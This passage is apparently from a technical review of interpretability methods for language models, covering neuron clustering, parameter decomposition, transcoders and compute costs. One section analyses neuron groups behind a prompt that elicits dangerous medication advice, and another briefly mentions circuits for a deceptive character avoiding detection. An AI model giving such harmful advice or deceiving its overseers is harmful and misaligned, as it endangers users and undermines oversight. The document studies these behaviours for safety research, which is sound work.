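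Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3000 to 2.3010. If restoring it where $f$ is true brings the loss down to 2.3001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else brings the loss down only to 2.3008, the inverse is 0.2. The score is therefore 0.8, just above the pass mark of 0.75. A function is allowed to be true at no more than half of all tokens, so one that picked tokens at random would score about 0.5 at most.

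The language model wrote 100 functions for each weight, and the best was then tested on new text. The table shows the share of nonzero MLP weights that passed:

| Model | Text used to write the function | New text | Reliable across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse, trained on code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
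| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives 12% to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any of these columns. The ICML abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones, which matches the results on new text. The strictest test gives 10% to 15% for sparse models and almost nothing for dense ones. On every version, most nonzero weights have no description that passes.

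The gap between sparse and dense models is more trustworthy than the percentages. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the shares by up to about 30 percentage points, but the four models stayed in the same order. A share therefore depends partly on how well the language model writes functions, and also on what the functions can express. For example, one weight stops the code model from closing a quotation too early. When the function could check only the current token, its best score was −0.98, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. Letting it look back up to eight tokens raised the score to 0.83. Functions like these can't easily express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person", so some weights may have a clear role that the method can't describe.

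Smaller units can also correct a label that is too simple. One neuron in the sparse model trained on stories looks like a detector of speech verbs such as "whispered". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 most influential of its 86 nonzero input weights and sorted them into five groups:

- six activate the neuron on speech verbs;
- three suppress it on verbs of thought, such as "believed";
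- one suppresses it on "would" and "could";
- seven respond to punctuation;
- three respond to specific words or phrases, such as "as".

Some of these descriptions, including the one for "would" and "could", fell below the pass mark. The five groups still explain more than the label "speech verbs" does, but they require 20 descriptions for one neuron. The descriptions also cover only when each weight matters, not what the model does with the result.

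Parameter decomposition was developed because a dense model's raw weights are a bad unit of analysis, so the poor results for dense models aren't evidence against it. A similar test on VPD's subcomponents would be more informative.

### Grouping the neurons in a graph

A person can read descriptions of 20 neurons, but the Dallas circuit has 257. Arora and colleagues admit that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. *ADAG*, from April 2026, replaces the hand-picking in their first study with software that sorts the neurons into groups and describes each group.

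Arora and colleagues start by giving each neuron two profiles. The input profile estimates how much each token of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation. The output profile estimates how much the neuron contributed to the logit of each likely next token. If $a$ is the neuron's activation, $x_i$ the vector for token $i$ and $z_j$ the logit of candidate $j$, the profiles are

$$\text{input}_i = x_i\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i},\qquad \text{output}_j = a\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial a}.$$

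Researchers usually label a neuron based on the text where it is most active and the words it directly promotes. This evidence can miss the neuron's effects on later tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to the correct next token was at an earlier position more than half the time.

The software then compares the neurons' profiles. For each prompt, it calculates the cosine similarity $p$ of two neurons' input profiles and the similarity $q$ of their output profiles, replaces negative values with 0, and takes the harmonic mean:

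$$s = \frac{2pq}{p+q}.$$

Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", with $p=0.9$, but tend to push the output in opposite directions, with $q=-0.3$. The harmonic mean gives a similarity of 0, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.3. The software is therefore unlikely to group a neuron that promotes "Austin" with one that suppresses it. The software averages $s$ over the prompts in which both neurons appear and passes the results to a standard clustering algorithm.

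On the state-capital questions, with 64 groups, almost no pairs of neurons in the same group had opposite effects on every candidate output, compared with 10.3% of pairs when k-means, a simpler algorithm, formed the groups. But the groups weren't sharply separated. Their silhouette score, which compares a neuron's similarity to its own group with its similarity to the nearest other group, was 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers also had to choose the number of groups themselves.

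Finally, language models describe each group's inputs and outputs, and another model condenses the two descriptions into a short label. To test the descriptions, Arora and colleagues used eight groups they had made by hand for the Dallas question. An expert and a language model described the same groups, and a simulator scored both by correlation:

| Group | Inputs: expert | Inputs: model | Outputs: expert | Outputs: model |
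|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.784 | 0.941 | 0.610 | 0.946 |
| Say a capital | 0.853 | 0.797 | 0.518 | 0.727 |
| Say Austin | 0.665 | 0.437 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Average of all eight | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The language model matched the expert on inputs and did better on outputs. However, its score was the best of 20 attempts, chosen with the same simulator that did the scoring. The descriptions were also tested on the prompts used to write them, so we don't know how well they work on new prompts. And hand-made groups are probably easier to describe than the ones the software finds.

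The labels for automatic groups are less reliable. The paper prints two sets of labels for the state-capital groups, and they sometimes disagree. Group 8 is labeled "not[factual city answers]" in one set and "not[Phoenix Arizona]" in the other, where "not" means the group suppresses such answers. The second label suggests that the group is about Arizona, but the group's longer description covers names of states, capitals and cities in general.

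### When the labels point the wrong way

Arora and colleagues also applied *ADAG* to a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous advice about medication. They traced about 150 variants of the prompt, sorted the neurons into 20 groups, and then removed or doubled each group's activations on the original prompt. Without any change, 28% of the replies were harmful. The table shows the percentage after each change:

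| Group's label | Removed | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

Removing the "pills safety redirect" group, which has only 13 neurons, made harmful replies far more common, as its label suggests, but also raised the share of incoherent replies from 5% to 21%. Removing the group triggered by the word "ridiculous" had an equally large effect on harmful replies in the opposite direction. Both results help explain why the prompt works, and they came from the original network's neurons.

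But two of the labels would mislead someone trying to make the model safer. Removing the group labelled "medication safety deflection" eliminated the harmful replies, and removing the one labelled "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them. This may be because *ADAG* traced only the first token of the reply, whereas the test judged whole replies. A group can promote a cautious opening and still lead to bad advice. The problem showed up only when the groups were removed, so even a plausible label needs a causal test before anyone relies on it.

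### Is readability the price of faithfulness?

Whether single units are harder to read seems to depend on the method. Neurons are harder to describe than transcoder features when a concept is rare or spread out, but VPD's subcomponents aren't noticeably harder, at least in one small model.

Direct explanations are harder to read when they cover a whole graph. Bushnaq and colleagues explained the two strongest pathways in their 150-part princess graph and didn't try to interpret the rest. Good labels for the parts wouldn't have been enough to explain the whole graph. In the bracket-closing graph, for example, the third attention layer alone uses 14 output subcomponents at the last token before the closing bracket. Eight of them seem to be active on or inside angle brackets or similar markup. Their labels are easy to understand but don't explain why the model needs eight.

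Of the 150 subcomponents in the princess prompt's graph, 95 also appear at the same positions in the prince prompt's graph, so a reader who understood the first graph would already know much of the second.

A graph's size is a poor measure of how much readability a method gives up, because a small graph may omit more, as the six-part princess graph did. *ADAG*'s diagram of the Dallas circuit is clear partly because it shows only the 50 strongest connections between groups. The complete version includes many weak groups with labels about other states, such as "Hawaii Hilo". Removing the "Hawaii Hilo" group alone barely changes the answer, but removing all the weak groups might.

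Attribution graphs built with transcoders are also clearer partly because they leave out some of the computation, through pruning and error terms. Comparing a pruned graph of 55 nodes with an adversarially tested graph of 150 nodes therefore exaggerates the advantage of replacement models. None of these studies made a fair comparison, which would use graphs that account for the same amount of computation and test how well people can use each one to predict the model's response to a change.

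Researchers can also make the model itself easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* found that making the weights sparser does this but reduces capability. A direct explanation of such a model can be both simple and faithful, but the model is weaker than one the same resources could have produced.

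## How large a model can the direct methods handle?

Most of the models people want explained are ordinary dense ones with billions of parameters, and few people would accept a weaker model just because its weights are easier to read. Whether a direct method can handle a model that large depends on how much training it needs once per model, how much computation it needs for each prompt, and how much has to fit in memory. Patching and gradient methods need no training, so nearly all their computation is done for each prompt. Parameter decomposition, like a transcoder, needs most of its computation before researchers can explain any prompt.

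### Counting the runs

Exact patching takes one run of the network for each unit or path. These are the numbers for one pair of prompts, with each unit patched at a single token:

| What is patched | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Every attention head | 144 | 1,024 |
| Every neuron | 36,864 | 458,752 |
| Every pair of neurons in different layers | 623 million | 102 billion |

The 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B form 496 pairs of layers, and each pair of layers contains 14,336², or about 206 million, pairs of neurons. At 100 runs per second, testing every head would take 10 seconds, every neuron 76 minutes and every such pair of neurons 32 years. Averaging over 100 pairs of prompts would increase the time for single neurons to five days.

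Attribution patching scores all the heads and neurons with two forward passes and one backward pass, whatever the size of the model. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is about four forward passes instead of 458,752. Only the model and its activations on the two prompts have to fit in memory.

The same three passes provide what is needed to score pairs of neurons, but there are still 102 billion scores to calculate. At two bytes each, they would fill 204 gigabytes for a single token. Researchers therefore choose neurons first and then trace only the connections among them. A backward pass from one neuron estimates how much every earlier neuron contributed to it, so 1,000 chosen neurons take at most 1,000 backward passes, whereas patching each of their 499,500 pairs would take a separate run.

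Exact search gets much harder when neurons can stand in for one another, because it then has to test groups of neurons. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in six layers of Llama 3.1 8B that make the model continue "an" with a word starting with a vowel. Removing any one of them barely changes the predictions, but removing all six changes them a lot (a median KL divergence of 4.99). Those layers contain 86,016 neurons, which form about 6 × 10²⁶ sets of six, far too many to test one by one.

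To find it, they used gradients to score every neuron's effect on the model's top prediction at the last token of each of ten million prompts, and kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer for each prompt. They then linked neurons that turned up together more often than chance and looked for tightly linked groups. Finally, they tested the groups with exact ablations on new prompts. When they removed every neuron in the six layers except these six neurons and four others that score highly on more than a fifth of all prompts, the median divergence was only 0.053. However, they left the other 26 layers and all the attention heads intact.

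This work, from November 2026, shows that gradient methods can cover a very large number of prompts in a fairly large model, but they explained few of the new ones. Some group of at most 128 neurons passed the tests for at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and for at least twelve layers on 3.3%. On the other prompts, the computation may not be concentrated in a few neurons, or the search may have missed the right groups.

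### What has to be trained first

Bushnaq and colleagues trained their VPD decomposition for 400,000 steps, each on 64 texts of 512 tokens, for a total of 13.1 billion tokens. They had trained the model on four times as many tokens, but each token took far more computation during decomposition, because the transformer that predicts causal importance is eight times the size of the model and every step runs the masked model several times. Based on a count of the matrix multiplications, the decomposition took roughly 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, about four times as many as training the model did. The same number of operations would be enough to run attribution patching on about 100 million pairs of 15-token prompts in Llama 3.1 8B.

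Cross-layer transcoders are expensive too. Draye and colleagues trained one for Llama 3.2 1B on 307 million tokens. It took 17 hours and 35 minutes on eight H100 chips, or about 141 chip-hours. If $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the width of the residual stream and $e$ the number of features per layer divided by $d$, their formula for the number of weights is

$$N = \frac{L(L+1)}{2}\,e\,d^2.$$

With $L=16$, $d=2048$ and $e=32$, this gives about 18 billion weights, for a model that has just over one billion. (The paper's figure of 27.4 billion is for $e=48$, a larger dictionary than this run used.) Doubling both the number of layers and the width would multiply the number of weights by more than 15.

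Memory was as much of a problem as compute. The CLT was too large to train on one chip, so Draye and colleagues divided its features among the eight. The stored activations would have filled about 20 terabytes. Compression cut this to around four but introduced a 12.5% error in the activations.

By the same kind of count, training this CLT took at most 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, about a third of what VPD took, for a model more than 15 times the size. The comparison is rough because the two methods decompose different things (VPD also covers the attention layers) and neither group was trying to minimise compute. Still, replacement models are clearly ahead on scale. A company could easily afford the few thousand chip-hours that Ameisen and colleagues estimated for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and Anthropic was already using a CLT on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, in early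 2025.

### The largest models so far

By late 2026, researchers had applied direct methods to some fairly large models, but often to only a small part of each:

| Method | Model | How much of it |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron circuits | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Selected neurons |
| VPD | Four-layer model, 67 million parameters | All 24 matrices in its layers |
| Targeted parameter decomposition | Twelve-layer model, 85 million parameters in its layers | What it uses on two prompts |
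| Rank-one parts tied to features | GPT-2 small | All 72 matrices in its layers |
| Rank-one parts tied to features | Qwen3 8B | One matrix |
| Sparse factors | GPT-2 small | All matrices in its layers |
| Sparse factors | Qwen3.5-27B | One matrix |
| CLT, for comparison | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Every MLP |

Exact patching isn't in the table because model size doesn't limit it in the same way. Researchers can patch a head in any model they can run and modify, as Zhang and Wang did in Llama 3.1 8B, but they can test only a limited number of units.

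The first row comes from a 2026 study. Shilov and colleagues cite it as evidence that small sets of neurons account for much of the behavior of a 35-billion-parameter model. Neuron circuits have thus made more progress than the other direct methods on models of a practical size.

A result for a single matrix in a large model shows only that the method runs on matrices of that size. A circuit involves many matrices in many layers, and errors that are harmless in one can add up across all of them. One such result comes from Yan and colleagues, who approximate a weight matrix as a product $AB$ of sparse factors, meaning that most entries of both matrices are zero. Each coordinate between $A$ and $B$ then serves as a unit with few connections. For one matrix in GPT-2 small, a few thousand tokens of text were enough to get a close approximation, while transcoders and VPD needed about a million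 or more.

When Yan and colleagues factorised every matrix in GPT-2 small's layers, the errors accumulated and the loss rose to 3.90. They reduced it to 3.44 by training the factors' nonzero entries to predict text. The factorisation and training together used only 20.6 million tokens. But the trained factors are a replacement model rather than a direct explanation of GPT-2, and that last stage of training doesn't reward them for computing their predictions the way GPT-2 does.

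The evidence on VPD in larger models is discouraging. Cao and colleagues trained it on one matrix in Gemma 2 2B and one in Qwen3 8B, then ran an intruder test in which guessing would score 0.20. VPD scored 0.20 on Gemma and 0.22 on Qwen. Their own method, which ties each rank-one part to a feature of the activations, scored 0.62 and 0.57.

This may not be a fair test of VPD. Cao and colleagues trained it on 2 billion tokens, less than a sixth of what Bushnaq and colleagues used on a far smaller model. They also predicted causal importance with a transformer of only five layers. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend using at least half as many layers as the model being decomposed, though their advice is for decomposing whole models. They expect larger models to require better searches for damaging masks, better predictions of causal importance and more compute. When they released VPD, its developers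 thought it was more or less ready for models that people care about, but nobody has yet published a full decomposition of one.

### Decomposing only what a task needs

If decomposing a whole model takes too much compute, researchers can instead find only the parts that matter for a particular kind of text. Antoine Vigouroux and Lee Sharkey introduced a method for this, targeted parameter decomposition, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (July 2026).

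Running the usual method on the target text alone doesn't fully determine the subcomponents. Suppose a matrix only receives the input (1, 0) on that text. A subcomponent that reads along (1, 0) and one that reads along (1, 5) respond identically, so training could produce either one. But on the input (0, 1), their activations are 0 and 5 respectively. Removing the second one to edit the model would therefore also damage the model's behaviour on other text.

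Targeted decomposition therefore trains on two streams of text at once, the target text and a sample of the model's ordinary training data. Each matrix also gets a catch-all component, equal to the original matrix minus the sum of its subcomponents. VPD has the same remainder but forces it to be tiny. Here it can be large, because it has to hold everything the target text doesn't use. The two streams get different treatment:

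| | Target text | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-all component | Removed, wholly or partly, in the most damaging way | Always fully on |
| Unneeded subcomponents | Removed, wholly or partly, in the most damaging way | Removed by random amounts |
| Penalty on causal importance | Yes | Yes |

On the target text, the subcomponents must produce the model's output without the catch-all. On other text, the catch-all does most of the computation, and each subcomponent must either be harmless to remove or count as needed, which incurs a penalty. The subcomponent that reads along (1, 5) would fail here as soon as (0, 1) appeared. The penalty also pushes any mechanism used only on other text into the catch-all, which isn't penalized.

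On the toy network with 100 inputs and 50 neurons, Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted three inputs and found exactly three subcomponents in the first matrix. Training took about 500 steps instead of 2,500. Five subcomponent slots were enough, whereas the full decomposition needs at least 100.

### From two lines of Python to all of CSS

They next used the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed, with just two target prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". The model continues these with "np" and "pd", as Python programmers conventionally do. Two runs from different random starts agreed well, especially on the directions that subcomponents read, and agreed less on write directions in the query and key matrices. Full VPD runs on this model have an average similarity of only about 0.5 for each direction, but their target is the whole of the Pile, which is much harder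 than two three-token prompts.

In another check, they decomposed the two prompts separately and together. Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint run, 18 matched subcomponents from only the numpy run, 19 matched subcomponents from only the pandas run, 32 matched subcomponents from both, and eight had no strong match. These pieces are coarser than VPD's, whose full decomposition uses 1,708 subcomponents on the same two prompts. Mechanisms that are always active together in fixed proportions on the target text can merge into a single piece, and this must happen often with only two short prompts.

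A broader test targeted CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. It used about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition and found 1,638 subcomponents, compared with 9,972 for the whole model. When Vigouroux and Sharkey ran the model with only these subcomponents, its predictions on CSS stayed fairly close to the original's (a KL divergence of about 0.6). On every other language they tested, the divergence was 2 or more, and on English text the reduced model mostly predicted "the".

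They couldn't remove CSS from the model by deleting all 1,638 subcomponents, because many of them are also used on other text. Instead, they looked for subcomponents that are often active on CSS but rarely elsewhere. One in the last MLP is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python, and another helps predict units such as "px" after a number. Removing these subcomponents made predictions on CSS worse and left predictions on the other languages unchanged.

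The saving depends on a narrow target. At 7% each, decomposing about 14 targets the size of CSS would take as much compute as decomposing the whole model. The pieces from separate runs also might not fit together, because each run merges different mechanisms.

### Swapping numpy and pandas

The largest model Vigouroux and Sharkey tried has twelve layers and 85 million parameters outside its token vectors, about the same as GPT-2 small. They targeted the same two prompts and found 248 subcomponents. Removing the subcomponents specific to one prompt stopped the model from completing it but hardly changed predictions on other text (a divergence below 0.01). A decomposition without the second stream of text produced subcomponents that reproduced the target predictions just as well, but removing them had heavy side effects.

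They then tried to rewire the model so that it would import numpy as "pd" and pandas as "np". They took one subcomponent specific to each prompt, kept what each one reads, and exchanged what they write. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the activations of the two subcomponents on their own prompts, the edit amounts to

$$W' = W - u_1v_1^{\top} - u_2v_2^{\top} + \frac{a_2}{a_1}\,u_2v_1^{\top} + \frac{a_1}{a_2}\,u_1v_2^{\top}.$$

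With $a_1=4$ and $a_2=2$, the numpy subcomponent now writes 4 × ½ = 2 units along $u_2$, the same amount the pandas prompt produced before the edit. The edit covered one pair of subcomponents in one layer's attention value matrix and one pair in the same layer's MLP.

The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in the middle of real code. On most other tokens the divergence stayed below 0.1, even where the original model predicts "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons. Training rewards the subcomponents for being removable but not for being exchangeable, so the successful swap is good evidence that they are real parts of the network. The researchers tried only these two pairs, so they didn't select the result from many attempts.

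Vigouroux and Sharkey say that short memorised sequences are easy to edit and that broader knowledge will be harder. They also warn that targeted decomposition finds only the part of a mechanism that the target text uses. In the five-feature toy network, targeting one feature recovered a rank-one part of the identity matrix, while targeting three recovered the whole matrix.

Their most serious caveat is that when two mechanisms do the same job, the method can keep one and leave the other in the catch-all. Someone trying to erase a fact would then miss the second copy. To look for such cases, they removed each subcomponent twice, once from the full model and once from a model with only the active subcomponents. If a subcomponent has a duplicate in the catch-all, removing it should have much less effect in the full model, where the duplicate is still present.

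The check was first tried on a toy network trained to copy a number in two separate ways, and it showed that the decomposition had missed many of the duplicates. The CSS decomposition also showed some signs of missing parts, but the numpy and pandas one did not. The check works for only a small share of subcomponents, so it can't rule out further gaps.

### Mechanisms that never switch off

More compute may not help with mechanisms that are active at nearly every token. The reader who worried that parameter decomposition might work poorly on the circuits most important for safety gave as examples the circuits for a deceptive character trying not to get caught and for planning ahead to steer a story to a certain ending. These might be needed at one token in 10,000 of ordinary training text, but much more often after later training turns the text predictor into an assistant.

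One of the developers replied that VPD can find parts that are in use almost all the time, such as the query and key pair behind attention to recent tokens. He conceded that circuits that are all in use at every token remain hard to tell apart. But if circuits are sometimes inactive, separating them should lower the training loss, unless they are active at exactly the same tokens. Success would then depend on how well the optimisation works.

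A small calculation shows why. Two mechanisms in the same matrix can split in more than one way:

$$u_1v_1^{\top}+u_2v_2^{\top} = \tfrac12(u_1+u_2)(v_1+v_2)^{\top}+\tfrac12(u_1-u_2)(v_1-v_2)^{\top}.$$

The left side keeps the two mechanisms separate and the right side mixes them, so when only the first mechanism is in use, the left side needs one piece and the right side needs both. If each mechanism is needed at a fraction $f$ of tokens, independently of the other, the correct split on the left needs $2f$ pieces per token on average and the mixed split on the right needs $2(2f-f^2)$.

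| How often each mechanism is needed | Pieces per token, correct split | Pieces per token, mixed split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token in 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |
| Half of all tokens | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 99% of tokens | 1.98 | 1.9998 |
| Every token | 2 | 2 |

At 99%, the correct split needs only about 1% fewer pieces, and training could easily miss such a small advantage. The developer's reply is right in principle, but not very reassuring for circuits that are almost always on. Because $f$ depends on the text, training on more text where the mechanism is inactive might help, but researchers would need to know where to find that text.

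Neuron circuits have the same problem. Shilov and colleagues found 17 neurons that were among the five most important in their layer on more than a fifth of prompts. They excluded these neurons from their groups but kept them switched on when testing whether a group was sufficient, so a prompt that counts as explained may still depend on neurons outside the explanation.
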